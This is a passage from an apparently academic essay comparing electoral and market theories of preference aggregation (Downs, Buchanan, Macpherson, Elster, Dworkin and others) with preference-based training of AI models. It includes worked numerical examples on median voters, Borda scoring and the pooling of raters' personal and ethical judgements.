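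Once both parties propose 3, neither can gain votes by changing its proposal. A party would lose the voters at 1, 2 and 3 if it proposed more, and those at 3, 8 and 9 if it proposed less. The equilibrium policy is therefore the position of the median voter, who has the same number of voters on each side.

The same reasoning works for any odd number of voters on a line. If a rival proposes a position above the median, every voter at or below the median is closer to the median than to the rival's position, and these voters are a majority. The same argument works in reverse for a position below the median. Downs borrowed this kind of model from the economist Harold Hotelling, who had used it in 1929 to study how competing firms choose where to locate.

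The average of the five positions is 4.6, but a party that proposed 4.6 would lose to one that proposed 3. If the voters at 8 and 9 wanted 80 and 90 per cent instead, the average would rise to 35.2 but the equilibrium would stay at 3. A vote, like a rater's comparison, shows which option a person prefers, but not by how much.

This doesn't make 4.6 the better policy. The voters' distances from the policy add up to 14 points at the median of 3 and 15.6 at the average of 4.6, so the median does less harm if every point matters equally. If large gaps hurt disproportionately, the distances could be squared before adding them, which gives 66 at the median and 53.2 at the average. Choosing between these measures requires a judgement about how to weigh people's losses, which can't be derived from the votes.

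### What the equilibrium guarantees

The result protects voters. A party that wanted to spend nothing on parks, or half the budget on them, would lose to a more moderate rival. If the middle voter's wishes changed, both parties would have to follow.

Some economists made stronger claims. According to Chirat, Gary Becker argued in 1958 that with many voters, regular elections and free entry for new parties, the electorate's preferences would completely determine policy and leave officials no discretion. In 1970 Bruno Frey set out a political counterpart to the first welfare theorem, under which an ideally competitive democracy reaches a Pareto efficient outcome. In the parks example, this guarantee is weak because it rules out only proposals below 1 per cent or above 9 per cent, the lowest and highest figures any voter wants. Every proposal from 1 to 9 per cent is efficient, since raising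 the figure makes the voter at 1 worse off and lowering it makes the voter at 9 worse off.

Even the median result depends on the policies fitting on a single line. With the 23 voters whose majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, two parties would reach no equilibrium, because whichever policy one party proposed, the other could propose one that beat it.

It also depends on people voting when neither party offers them much. Downs recognised this and argued that parties must keep their ideologies different enough to attract voters to the polls. Suppose that anyone more than 4 points from both parties stays at home. With both parties at 3, the voters at 8 and 9 don't vote, so either party can win by two votes to one by moving to 2. The parties can then settle at 2, the median of the three people still voting, and the town spends even less because the two people who wanted the most spending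 stayed at home.

### Why voting differs from buying

In "Individual Choice in Voting and the Market" (1954), translated into French as *Vote et marché*, James Buchanan argues that the phrase "one dollar, one vote" hides important differences between voting and market choice. He compares the two from the chooser's point of view and finds six contrasts.

| | Buying | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | The buyer gets what they choose | The voter can't know which option will win |
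| Sense of taking part | Buyers act as if society's choices were outside their control | Voters know they are helping to choose for the group |
| Responsibility | It falls entirely on the buyer | Voters share it, and anyone can abstain |
| Options | Money can be divided among many goods | A vote usually goes to one of several exclusive options |
| Coercion | Nobody overrules a purchase | Losers must accept what they voted against |
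| Power | People usually have unequal amounts of money | People ideally have equal votes |

These differences can lead the same person to rank the same options differently. In Buchanan's example, a man votes for the prohibition of alcohol while still visiting his bootlegger, and sees no inconsistency. He may be applying his tastes when he buys and his values when he votes. But Buchanan also shows how self-interest alone can explain such behavior. A businessman might put up a billboard while his competitors are free to do so, yet vote to ban all billboards because he would be better off if nobody had one. The job applicants are in the same position, so the models they buy would be misleading evidence of the rule they want.

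Buchanan argues that a voter faces few immediate consequences for a mistake and so has less reason to think carefully than a buyer does. Someone who votes for a public project that won't benefit them may be acting generously, or may have failed to consider what else the money could have paid for. He concludes that markets are better for individual rationality and freedom from coercion, while voting may be better for encouraging people to consider the general interest. He also warns that more rational individual choices don't necessarily produce a more rational social result.

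His comparison undermines the idea that votes and purchases measure the same preference. Downs could still use the market model to predict how parties behave. But anyone who treats the equilibrium as a measure of what people want has to specify whether that means what people want for themselves or for the group.

### Macpherson's critique

Macpherson joked in 1961 that political scientists were wearing economists' "cast-off clothing", because they had adopted the idea of a self-balancing price system just as economists were paying more attention to powerful blocs. *The Life and Times of Liberal Democracy* (Macpherson, 1977) presents the market view as the third of four models and calls it equilibrium democracy. Macpherson argued that leading political models since Hobbes had both explained how a system worked and justified it, so he assessed this one by how adequately it described, explained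 and justified democracy.

**Descriptive adequacy** is how closely the model matches what happens. Parties do compete for votes, and voters mostly choose from what the parties offer. But an ordinary competitive market has many sellers, while an electorate may have only two or three parties with any chance of governing. If both parties in the parks example depended on a donor who opposed spending more than 2 per cent, they might both stay at 2. The voter who wants 3 per cent could not change this unless one party offered more or a new party entered.

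**Explanatory adequacy** concerns whether voters' demands explain the policies that parties supply. They do only if the demands don't come from the parties. Suppose a campaign persuades the voter at 3 to want 6 per cent. The median is now 6, both parties move there, and the result counts as perfect responsiveness to voters in the model. An observer who saw only the final positions couldn't tell whether a party had followed opinion or created it.

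This objection is weaker against Schumpeter, who had already shifted attention from voters to the competing leaders. Chirat distinguishes "demand-side democracy", in which citizens' preferences determine the outcome, from "supply-side democracy", in which large organisations do. He argues that economists tend towards the supply-side view as they abandon the assumptions of perfect competition. Downs himself moved in that direction when he added uncertainty to his model. Macpherson's objection is therefore strongest against the version with full information and against Becker's claim that officials would have no discretion.

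**Justificatory adequacy** concerns whether the model gives people a good reason to support the system. Consumer sovereignty in goods markets already favours those with more money. In politics everyone may have one vote, but influence also takes money, free time, education and confidence. In *Abstractions and Political Theory*, a critical review of the book, Minogue (1979) reports that Macpherson stresses that poorer people take less part in politics. When political purchasing power is this unequal, the equilibrium reflects the demands people can make effective, which may be quite different from their needs. This can happen without anyone losing the right to vote, as with the two voters who stayed at home.

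Macpherson also thought that the market model no longer treated democracy as a moral aim. He admired John Stuart Mill's idea that taking part in public life develops people's abilities, and believed democracy could be a "morally transformative force". According to Minogue, many who held the market view thought democracy couldn't work if every citizen wanted a say on every question, and some even considered apathy necessary. Their model can be used to assess whether voters get the policies they prefer, but it provides no way to count it as a loss if citizens never learn to argue with their neighbours or consider anyone else's position.

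Market theory may even be incompatible with the self-government it is supposed to support. Self-government requires people who can set and revise their own ends, whereas the standard theory of markets takes a person's ends as given and reduces action to pursuing them efficiently. On this view, a society organised around the theory weakens consumers' ability to think about what they want and workers' ability to direct what they do. The theory can also misdescribe coercion, because under it a worker who must accept a job or lose her home appears to have made a free contract. But the claim that such a society weakens people's abilities needs evidence about how markets affect them, since leaving an ability out of a theory doesn't destroy it in real people.

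King (2012), in *Economic theories of democratic legitimacy*, associates the American judge Richard Posner with the principle that political outcomes are legitimate if people widely and voluntarily accept them. King objects that legitimacy matters most when the state forces people to obey a law they reject. The principle permits coercion mainly where people already accept the outcome and there is little need for it. The equilibrium explains why the voters at 8 and 9 lost, but it doesn't give them a reason to obey. They may have a reason because every vote counted equally, but that reason comes from a principle of fairness and would apply even if the parties had never converged.

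### Is the voter only an abstraction?

Minogue replies that Macpherson mistakes a scientific abstraction for a description of human beings. An economist can treat workers as a factor of production without denying that they have families and ambitions. In the same way, Dahl could study people as political consumers while knowing that they were also loving parents or developers of their own abilities. Minogue compares the model with the old maxim that whoever designs a constitution should suppose all men to be knaves. David Hume thought it curious that the maxim could be "true in politics" and "false in fact". The maxim is useful because a constitution has to work even if only a few people are knaves.

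Minogue also defends the consumer. Advertising influences some purchases, but he thinks nobody can push that argument far without treating most people as gullible fools. Some people who avoid politics feel shut out, but many are simply bored by it. Universities have plenty of committees on which their members can have a say, but most would rather do something else. Minogue thinks it dogmatic to treat this lack of interest as a moral failing.

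His defence works well when the model is used to predict how parties behave, but less well when it is used to justify the result. A prediction about where two parties will stand can leave out the voters' love for their children. Minogue says that Dahl and his colleagues, as self-conscious political scientists, mostly wanted nothing to do with an "ethical component". Without one, the model alone can't show that the equilibrium is good for the people who live under it. Becker went beyond prediction and used his ideal democracy to argue that free elections and free markets deserved similar respect.

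Macpherson could also have answered with his view that people's beliefs about their political system are part of the system, because they affect what people will tolerate and demand. If voters come to think of themselves as customers, they may stop expecting to take part in decisions, which could make the abstraction more accurate. Neither he nor Minogue offers evidence about how often this happens.

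Macpherson's own models simplify as well. Leiss (1988), in the sympathetic study *C. B. Macpherson*, says that Macpherson liked to contrast mutually exclusive pictures of society and that readers shouldn't take them literally. Leiss also thinks that Macpherson held so firmly to his picture of capitalism that he overlooked some major social changes during his lifetime. Minogue adds that many political decisions, such as those about Canada's federal future or Britain's possible switch to metric measurements, don't distribute goods in any obvious sense. His target is Macpherson's talk of "political commodities", but the objection applies equally to anyone who believes that parties literally sell things.

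### Competition as discovery

In a more recent defence, *Democracy as a competitive discovery process*, Cowen, Schliesser and Trantidis give up the equilibrium. They accept that voters know little about politics, politicians are often opportunists, and a few parties dominate, but argue that competition still helps parties find out what people want. A party bases its programme on a guess, then learns from polls, protests and election results where it went wrong, and its rivals gain if it fails to adjust.

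Cowen and colleagues compare democracy with markets for digital services, which are also far from perfectly competitive. Large platforms benefit from having many users, and people find it hard to leave. Yet during the COVID-19 pandemic, Zoom, then a fairly small company, took a large share of video calling from Google Meet and Microsoft's Skype. Two or three strong competitors can therefore be enough to make a company lose users after a serious mistake. They expect competition to eliminate especially bad options but not to find the best one. They regard it as necessary but not sufficient for good results, and recommend reforms to strengthen it, such as easier ballot access for small parties and electoral districts that politicians don't draw themselves.

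Parties also have to sell policies in bundles, which makes it difficult to learn from a result. Cowen and colleagues quote the former British prime minister Tony Blair, who warned that each policy in a programme can be popular while the whole programme is not. Suppose that a party proposes three policies to five voters:

| | Longer park hours | Night buses | New library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | For | Against | Against |
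| Voter 2 | Against | For | Against |
| Voter 3 | Against | Against | For |
| Voter 4 | For | For | For |
| Voter 5 | For | For | For |

Each policy has the support of three of the five voters, but voters 1, 2 and 3 each oppose two of the policies. If people vote for the programme only when they support most of it, it loses three to two.

The discovery argument is a good answer to the complaint that politics has too few suppliers, but not to the complaint that parties shape demand, which Cowen and colleagues accept. In their account, politicians respond to public preferences when they must and shape them when they can, and taking part in politics helps form a public's identity. They also acknowledge that a law binds everybody, so no single policy can satisfy people whose values conflict, although changes of government and local variation can help. They defend a process for correcting mistakes.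 Its value depends on further elections that the government can lose, not on any single result accurately measuring what the public wants.

### Preference training as an election

Preference training can be compared with this model part by part, but only as an analogy, and each part of the comparison fails in some respect.

| Part of the model | In an election | In preference training | Where the comparison breaks |
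|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Parties that want to govern | A developer whose models write the answers | The same developer often supplies both answers, so it wins whichever one the rater picks |
| Voter | A citizen who will live under the result | A rater | The developer chooses the raters, who may never use the model |
| Ballot | A choice between whole programmes | A choice between two answers to one question | Nobody has to choose between complete models |
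| Equilibrium | A policy that no rival can beat | The behaviour that training settles on | Standard training maximises a score and has no rival who can exploit a mistake |

The last difference can change the outcome even when the same five people take part in both systems. Suppose they rate three answers about how much the town should spend on parks, which recommend 3, 7 and 12 per cent, and each rater prefers the figure closest to their own. The 3 per cent answer beats each of the others by three votes to two, so its average vote share is 0.6. The 7 per cent answer gets 0.4 against 3 per cent, but all five raters prefer it to 12 per cent, so its average is 0.7. Under the idealised conditions in which reward scores follow the Borda count, the reward model would rank 7 per cent first. The two parties would have settled on 3 per cent, and the average of the five people's preferred figures is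 4.6 per cent.

Nash learning is closer to Downs's model and would choose 3 here. But the competing models usually belong to one developer, and losing a comparison has no consequence like a party's loss of office.

The difference between ballots matters for the reason Blair described. Raters approve answers one at a time, much as pollsters ask about separate policies, but users receive a single model that combines the effects of all their approvals. A majority could prefer each of three changes to a model and still like the old model better than one with all three. To find out whether they do, the developer would have to ask people to compare the finished models.

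Buchanan's contrasts also place raters in an odd position. Like voters, they help to choose something for other people, share responsibility with many others and lose little if they are wrong. But a rater who sees only two answers on a screen may have no sense of taking part in a group decision, which Buchanan thought might be why voters consider the general interest. Raters can therefore have as little incentive as voters to think carefully, and lack the reason voters have to consider other people.

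Competition between AI companies restores one part of the model, since paying customers can leave a company much as voters can leave a party. Macpherson's objections still apply with little change. The market has few large suppliers, and heavy users and business customers have more purchasing power than others. The answers that raters compare also usually come from the developers' own models. Raters who dislike all of those answers can't add one of their own, whereas dissatisfied voters can at least try to put up their own candidate.

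## The ethical component: personal wants and judgements about what is right

Buchanan's prohibitionist votes to ban alcohol but still visits his bootlegger. An observer would draw opposite conclusions about whether he wants alcohol to be available depending on whether they saw only his purchases or only his vote. Step 2 of the proxy argument assumes that a rater's preferences reflect the rater's values. This is safe only if the rater's personal wants agree with their judgements about what is right, or if the developer knows which of the two the labels resemble.

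An ethical preference ranks outcomes by what a person judges right or good for everyone, rather than by what suits them personally. Economists have used this idea for decades, but they don't all distinguish personal wants from moral judgements in the same way.

### Harsanyi, Arrow and Sen

Suppose a town of ten households is deciding whether to levy a tax for school meals. Nine households would each lose 1 unit of well-being, and the tenth, whose children often go hungry, would gain 15. In "Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility" (1955), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's subjective preferences, the ones she actually has, from her ethical preferences, which she has only when she forces herself to be impartial. He thought such moments might be rare.

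A childless voter in one of the nine households may have a subjective preference against the tax. To find her ethical preference, she imagines that she is equally likely to live in any of the ten households, with the tastes as well as the circumstances of the people there. The tax is then worth (15 − 9)/10 = 0.6 units to her on average, so she favours it. If uᵢ is the well-being of person i, the same test ranks outcomes for n people by

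W = (1/n) · Σ uᵢ

Kenneth Arrow drew a looser distinction in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the book that contains his theorem. A person's tastes are her ranking of outcomes by what she would consume, and her values are her ranking once she has added her general standards of equity. The voter's values might lead her to favour the tax because she thinks no child should go hungry, or to oppose it because she thinks parents should feed their own children. Arrow did not require values to be impartial. He even allowed them to include standards of "pecuniary emulation", the wish to keep up with other people's spending, so a value in his sense need not be ethical.

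Amartya Sen's "Rational Fools" (1977) distinguishes sympathy from commitment. A voter who supports a tax to feed hungry children acts from sympathy if their hunger upsets her and she supports the tax to feel better. She acts from commitment if she expects the tax to leave her worse off, all things considered, but supports it because she thinks hunger is wrong. Sen regarded sympathy as egoistic in an important sense, since the sympathetic person is still pursuing her own welfare. Commitment breaks the link between what people choose and what benefits them, which economists rely on when they infer welfare from choices.

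The three distinctions can therefore classify the same attitude differently. A father's devotion to his children may lead him to make real sacrifices, so Sen would call it commitment, but Harsanyi would call it a subjective preference because it isn't impartial. Harsanyi also requires ethical preferences to follow average well-being, whereas a committed person might believe that some acts are wrong whatever their effect on the average. A developer who wants ethical preferences has to decide which kind to ask for, and a click on the better of two answers doesn't distinguish between them.

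### The consumer and the citizen

The most direct argument against treating personal wants as a guide to public decisions comes from Elster, in *The Market and the Forum*. His target is social choice theory, which he takes to assume that people bring fixed preferences to politics and that the task is to combine them. His argument runs as follows:

1. Consumer sovereignty is acceptable to the extent that a person chooses between options that differ only in how they affect that person.
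2. Political options also differ in how they affect other people.
3. Those people may legitimately object if defective preferences decide the outcome.
4. So the justification for deferring to consumers doesn't carry over to citizens.

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because many purchases affect other people. Buying a cheap shirt, for example, affects the person who sewed it. Elster's phrase "to the extent" allows for this, so his argument limits consumer sovereignty in shops as well as in politics. He concedes that a mechanism for combining preferences might work if people harmed one another only by treading on each other's feet or dumping rubbish in each other's gardens. But politics also has to create justice, and he thinks adding up private wants is the wrong way to do that.

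The third premise depends on what counts as defective. Elster distrusts wants that people have adjusted to what they can get, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes out of reach are sour. That fault lies in how the want arose, but a want can also be bad because of its content. Elster's fairly uncontroversial examples are spiteful and sadistic desires. He tentatively adds the desire for goods that only a few people can have, such as an income twice the average, since one way to get it is to make sure that others earn less. Either fault can occur without the other. A desire to help the poor may be admirable but not autonomous if someone picked it up by copying the neighbours, and Elster can't rule out that a person's spite is autonomous.

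Elster's conclusion removes one reason for deferring to citizens' preferences, but it does not reject voting, which can still be defended on other grounds, such as the fairness of giving each person an equal say when people disagree. It does count against treating the total of those preferences as a measure of what is right. Macpherson objected that the market model had dropped democracy's moral aim of developing people's abilities, whereas Elster's objection does not depend on whether taking part in politics develops them.

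The best-known illustration of the difference between what people want and what they think is right comes from the philosopher Mark Sagoff. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes asking his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort at Mineral King, a wild valley in California's Sierra Nevada. Few had visited the valley or expected to, but many more said they would go if the resort were built. Yet almost all of them thought building it would be wrong, so a market survey would have found strong demand for the resort among people who opposed it.

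Sagoff concluded that people have separate preferences as consumers and as citizens, but some of the gap has a simpler explanation. Once the resort exists, staying home would not bring back the wilderness, so a student can visit the resort and still consistently wish that nobody had built it. The students also gave up nothing by opposing the resort, which is Buchanan's worry about voters, and some might have changed their minds if stopping it had meant giving up a holiday. Neither point justifies step 2, because even on the simpler explanation, what someone chooses from the options in front of her is poor evidence of which options she thinks ought to exist.

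### Counting moral views as preferences

A defender of aggregation can answer all this by counting more kinds of preference. If the students prefer an empty valley, the economist can weigh that preference against their liking for skiing and go with the stronger one. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002) similarly treats a person's attachment to a principle of fairness like any other taste, which affects welfare to the degree that satisfying it matters to that person. This approach counts every preference, and nobody has to judge which convictions deserve to be considered. Elster reports the fear behind it, that power-seeking people would capture any institution set up to remove bad preferences.

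It also helps with a case he raises himself. Combining the self-interested wants of living people may protect them from one another's rubbish, but it doesn't protect people who aren't born yet. If the living care about future generations and the count includes that concern, the unborn get some protection, though only as much as the living choose to give.

Ronald Dworkin raised the objection of **double counting** in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, about what other people get. In one of his examples, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Suppose that 45 residents would use the theatre, 40 would use the pool and 15 would use neither. The theatre wins on personal preferences, but if the 15 back the pool because they admire athletes, the pool wins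 by 55 to 45. The swimmers then benefit from other people's approval as well as their own preferences, and the theatregoers lose because their neighbours think less of their pastime.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in "Between Utility and Rights" (1979) that nobody in such a case has voted twice. Each of the 15 has one preference and the town counts it once. Ignoring it would be undercounting. Hart is right about the votes, but some algebra shows what Dworkin was worried about. Let uⱼ be what person j personally gains from a policy, and let aᵢⱼ be how much person i cares about that gain, with zero for indifference and a negative number for ill will. If person i reports a preference that includes this concern, it is

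vᵢ = uᵢ + Σ aᵢⱼuⱼ, summed over everyone else

Adding up everybody's reports gives

Σ vᵢ = Σ (1 + cⱼ) · uⱼ, where cⱼ is the total concern that others have for j

Each person reports their preferences only once, but the gains of someone others care about get more weight. If ten people all care equally about one another, their weights rise equally and the ranking of policies stays the same. Dworkin's problem appears when concern is uneven. If the other nine each value a popular person's gains at 0.1 of their own, that person's gains get a weight of 1.9, while the gains of someone nobody else cares about get a weight of 1.

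Spiteful preferences can even make a person's weight negative. If nine people each count every unit a tenth person gains as a loss of 0.2 to themselves, her weight is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. A policy that harms her by 1 unit and has no other effect then raises the total by 0.8. Anyone who consistently defends counting every preference has to accept this result. Harsanyi rejected it. In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum, on the grounds that a theory based on goodwill towards other people shouldn't give weight to hostility towards them.

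Excluding these preferences isn't simple. Dworkin pointed out that prejudice can shape a preference that looks personal, such as a white student's wish for white classmates. Someone also has to decide which preferences are malicious, and adding up preferences can't make that ethical judgement. Robert Goodin's "Laundering Preferences" (1986) offers a milder method. As Elster describes it, people censor their own preferences before they are counted, which Goodin thinks is acceptable even to someone who distrusts outside censors. The method depends on people being willing to leave out preferences they would be ashamed to defend.

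Another difficulty is that judgements about what is right can be mistaken. Evidence that skiing is wrong can't refute a person's desire to ski, though she may change her mind. Someone who believes that a ski resort would destroy a rare habitat, or that this would be unjust to later generations, makes a claim that others can dispute with facts and arguments. Sagoff thought that an economist who prices such a belief as if it were a desire makes a category mistake. Money can compensate the skier for a lost holiday, but offering the conservationist money to accept what she considers a wrong looks more like a bribe.

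Counting judgements can still make sense, because several people's views may be better evidence than one person's. Suppose 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but only about 2 per cent of the time if each person's chance is 40 per cent. This result goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century, and it gives a reason to count judgements other than satisfying people. It also depends on conditions that don't apply to wants. A want for a pool counts even if the person knows little about pools, and it counts for more if it is stronger. A judgement loses its value as evidence if everyone has copied it from the same source, and stating it more passionately doesn't make it truer. People who doubt that moral claims can be true will reject this contrast, but they still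 need a reason to let malice count in proportion to its strength.

A developer can enter moral views as preferences without technical difficulty. But adding them up means treating a person's need, a neighbour's opinion of her and an argument about justice as the same kind of quantity, so the result will be hard to describe as either the group's welfare or its considered view.

### What the rater is asked

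A rater choosing a recipe for her own dinner is close to the case where Elster accepts consumer sovereignty, but his second premise applies when her choice helps decide how a model answers millions of people. "Which answer do you like?" and "Which answer should everyone get?" can therefore be different questions about the same two answers.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) includes a request from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and wants to know how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The manager would presumably like an answer that helps, but the women who would lose the jobs would not see the reply. When participants scored possible features of a reply, they marked down helping the manager within the law and favoured a clear moral objection to discrimination. They were judging somebody else's request, which may have made it easier to think as citizens.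 Raters in PRISM had less reason to think this way because they scored replies to their own questions.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that respondents describing their ideal model occasionally separated what users desire from the "greater good" without being prompted to. Eighteen per cent opposed a model that tries to influence its users. Some thought it should be impartial, and others thought people should make their own decisions. Many of these wishes are about how a model should treat anyone, including people with quite different tastes.

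The closest thing to a direct comparison is a dataset from the same OpenAI project as Hitzig and colleagues' study. According to its documentation on Hugging Face, 1,012 people judged sets of four answers to mostly contentious questions. They marked any answers they found unacceptable, then ranked the four twice, first by their own values and preferences and then by what would be best for the world. The data contain 18,384 assessments with both rankings and a written reason for each.

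One question asked whether people should stop eating beef. Fourteen people ranked the answers twice, once by personal preference and once by what was best for the world. Eight gave the same ranking both times, four changed it only by making or breaking ties, and two reversed the order of at least one pair. These small changes widened the lead of an answer that weighed environmental, health, ethical and cultural considerations over one that defended eating beef as a personal right. The first answer won by 7 to 6 with one tie on personal preference, and by 8 to 3 with three ties on what was best for the world.

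Fourteen people and one question can't establish a general pattern, and the design makes the difference hard to interpret. Everyone gave the personal ranking first. Some may have repeated it to save effort or seem consistent, while others may have looked for something to change because the researchers had asked again. The first question also invited people to use their values, and several raters gave moral reasons for their "personal" rankings, for example that an answer imposed an opinion or ignored individual freedom. So a small gap between the rankings might mean that wants and judgements agree, or that people had already given their judgements the first time.

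No published analysis appears to compare the two rankings across this dataset, and no published experiment appears to randomly assign AI raters to a personal or an ethical question. A clean test would ask each rater only one of the two questions about the same set of answers, including some that benefit the user at someone else's expense. Without such a test, nobody knows how much the question's wording would change a trained model.

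OpenAI's use of the study shows why the choice of question matters. *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's own preferences with rankings by a model applying the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. The two agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledged that the study was designed to reveal individual preferences on particular requests, without necessarily considering wider social effects such as political persuasion at scale. Staff then weighed those effects in an internal review. In Elster's terms, participants expressed their wants, while the company made much of the judgement about other people. Participants may also have had views about the wider effects, but they were asked only for their preferences.

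### Related experiments on framing

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested a related distinction with a much better design. The researchers wrote simple rules for clothing, school meals, pet dogs and online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. One group of participants said whether each feature was present, and the researchers recorded a violation if any was. Another group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. Each of the four sets contained 2,000 items, and 20 people judged every item under each condition.

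The two procedures gave different answers, although logically they should have agreed. The share of people whose answers implied a violation differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and pets. People were usually more lenient when they had to say that something broke a rule. The verdicts differed significantly for 37.8 per cent of the meals and 3.5 per cent of the comments. The gap remained when the first group was told the purpose of the judgement, for instance that the clothes should suit an office or school. Models trained on the first group's labels reported too many violations compared with the second group's verdicts.

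This undermines the hope that a developer can ask an easier question and convert the answers into moral verdicts. It isn't evidence about wants and ethical preferences, because neither group said what it liked.

Decisions about money provide another kind of evidence. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, both get nothing. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool told some players that their decisions would train an AI system. WashU, the researchers' university, reports that, among 213 participants, those who believed they were training AI rejected unfair offers more often than the control group, even when they stood to gain nothing from the training. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) followed this with five studies, reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*,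 in which people again changed their behaviour to instil the habits they wanted in AI.

Unlike raters who click on an answer, these players gave up real money. But a rejected offer also punishes the proposer, so it could express either a commitment to fairness or resentment. The rejections therefore don't establish that knowing they were training an AI made players act as citizens rather than consumers. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool notes that the researchers didn't ask people about their motives and that participants may not have felt much obligation to make AI more ethical. The setting might have brought out a natural tendency to refuse bad offers.

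The wording of a question can also change people's labels even when their goals stay the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. Each move lost 1 point, each coin earned 1 and reaching the goal earned 50. One clip might show more points collected while the other showed better decisions. Changing only the question moved people towards one of these standards, but the effect was significant only for some standards in some settings. Training people to apply a standard worked better, although in a follow-up experiment the training for one standard didn't carry over to a new task.

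A developer with a clear scoring rule can choose the standard openly and train raters to use it, but there is no agreed rule for judging what is "best for everyone". Some raters will apply something like Harsanyi's test, some a religious duty, and others will guess what the researchers want to hear. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers need to establish whether a response is a preference before considering how to combine it with others. Researchers would also have to establish what kind of preference it is.

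A standard reward model has no place to store that information. Suppose 60 of 100 raters like a flattering answer more than a blunt one, but 70 of the same 100 think everyone should get the blunt one. If half the labels record what raters like, half record what they think everyone should get, and the developer pools them, the blunt answer gets (40 + 70)/2 = 55 per cent, which matches neither the 40 per cent who like it more nor the 70 per cent who think everyone should get it.

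### What a bare preference leaves out

Even a developer who asked only the ethical question would record just a choice between two answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept because it says that one option is better without saying in what way. Thick concepts such as honesty, humour and health combine a description with an evaluation. Calling an answer honest both praises it and describes how it relates to the facts, but a reward score records only the evaluation.

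Losing the raters' reasons matters when a model has to handle a new case. Two raters may reject the answer that helps the manager avoid hiring women, one because it exposes the firm to a lawsuit and the other because it is unfair. Now suppose a landlord asks how to keep out families with children in a place where this is legal. The first rater would no longer object, but the second still would, for the same reason as before. Their identical labels on the first case don't indicate which way the model should generalise to the second.

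A defender could reply that enough varied comparisons would eventually separate fear of lawsuits from concern about fairness, and that reward models start from language models that have already learned a lot about such concepts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that language models may approximate the meaning of many evaluative terms, but think that decisions alone may reveal too little about what those terms mean. For example, judging whether an act is helpful means working out what someone is trying to achieve and then whether the act made it easier. A model could learn that helpful answers tend to contain numbered steps without learning the concept of helpfulness at all.

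Their other main objection is that using a single score means assuming that all values are commensurable, so that some exchange rate always exists between them. They give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country where she would have material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good.

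A standard test shows the difference. Suppose somebody offers her a small grant if she stays, which makes staying clearly better than it was. If the original options had been exactly equal, she would now stay. But she may be just as torn as before. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and they cite experiments which found that real people have such incomplete preferences.

Bradley–Terry scores can't represent this pattern of choices. If her choices between staying and leaving split evenly, the two must have the same score. If she picks staying with the grant over staying without it 88 per cent of the time, the grant must add 2 points. The model must then predict that she will choose staying with the grant over leaving 88 per cent of the time, but she is still evenly split between those two options. More data will show the prediction is wrong, but no set of scores can fit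 all three comparisons.

Some of the wishes that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale collected can be read as limits on what a model may do. One respondent wanted a model never to recommend anything "underhanded, unfair or illegal". Read literally, this wish allows no exceptions, however much more helpful the model would be. A score that adds up good and bad features would allow an exception if the added helpfulness were great enough, unless the developer gave the limit infinite weight.

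To keep these distinctions, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each relevant concept, weighs the results against each other where possible, and then acts. The weighing can leave some options unranked. They offer this model as a description of how people decide, and propose that AI systems instead follow standards that people agree on for each role a system plays.

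Hitzig and colleagues try to recover some of the missing reasons. Besides ranking answers, their participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could write their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 questions and about 15,000 criteria. Scores built from these criteria predicted an individual's choice between new answers a little over 60 per cent of the time and matched the crowd's overall order for about three quarters of pairs. Anyone who disagrees with a score can find and dispute the criterion responsible, which isn't possible with a reward model.

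To produce a score, though, Hitzig and colleagues had to put the criteria back on one scale. They multiplied each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of its number of raters, so a criterion with 16 raters counted twice as much as one with the same average rating but a single rater. Some criteria contradicted each other. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out religious commentary unless the user requested it, and another was to include the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues say that any single score for such a question reflects a particular compromise, and that other ways of combining the criteria would be as defensible.

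A model has to give some answer, just as the woman in the example has to stay or leave, but a person can act without ranking the options and can say that she was torn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning a reward function suits narrow tasks where people are willing to trade off their values. Choosing the clearer of two summaries may be such a task, but deciding whether a model should help the landlord is much less likely to be one.

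## The endogenous component: wants shaped by the system that serves them

A system that is supposed to respond to people's personal wants and moral judgements may also help shape them. Economists call preferences shaped in this way endogenous, and the problem they create is much older than AI. It affects step 5 of the proxy argument, which assumes that the pooled result remains a valid target once a system is in use.

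Suppose a town has spent its transport budget on roads for decades, and the council asks residents whether they would like buses instead. Four residents say no.

| Process | How the resident came to say no |
|---|---|
| Advertising | He grew up with advertisements that linked driving with success, and he looks down on buses |
| Adaptation | She can't drive, and after years of staying in every evening she no longer wants to go out |
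| Habit and learning | He has driven to work for twenty years and has learned to enjoy it |
| Rewarded motives | Her employer pays her for each client she visits, and she has come to resent any waiting, even at weekends |

The council sees four identical answers and takes them as support for spending the money on roads.

### The circularity objection

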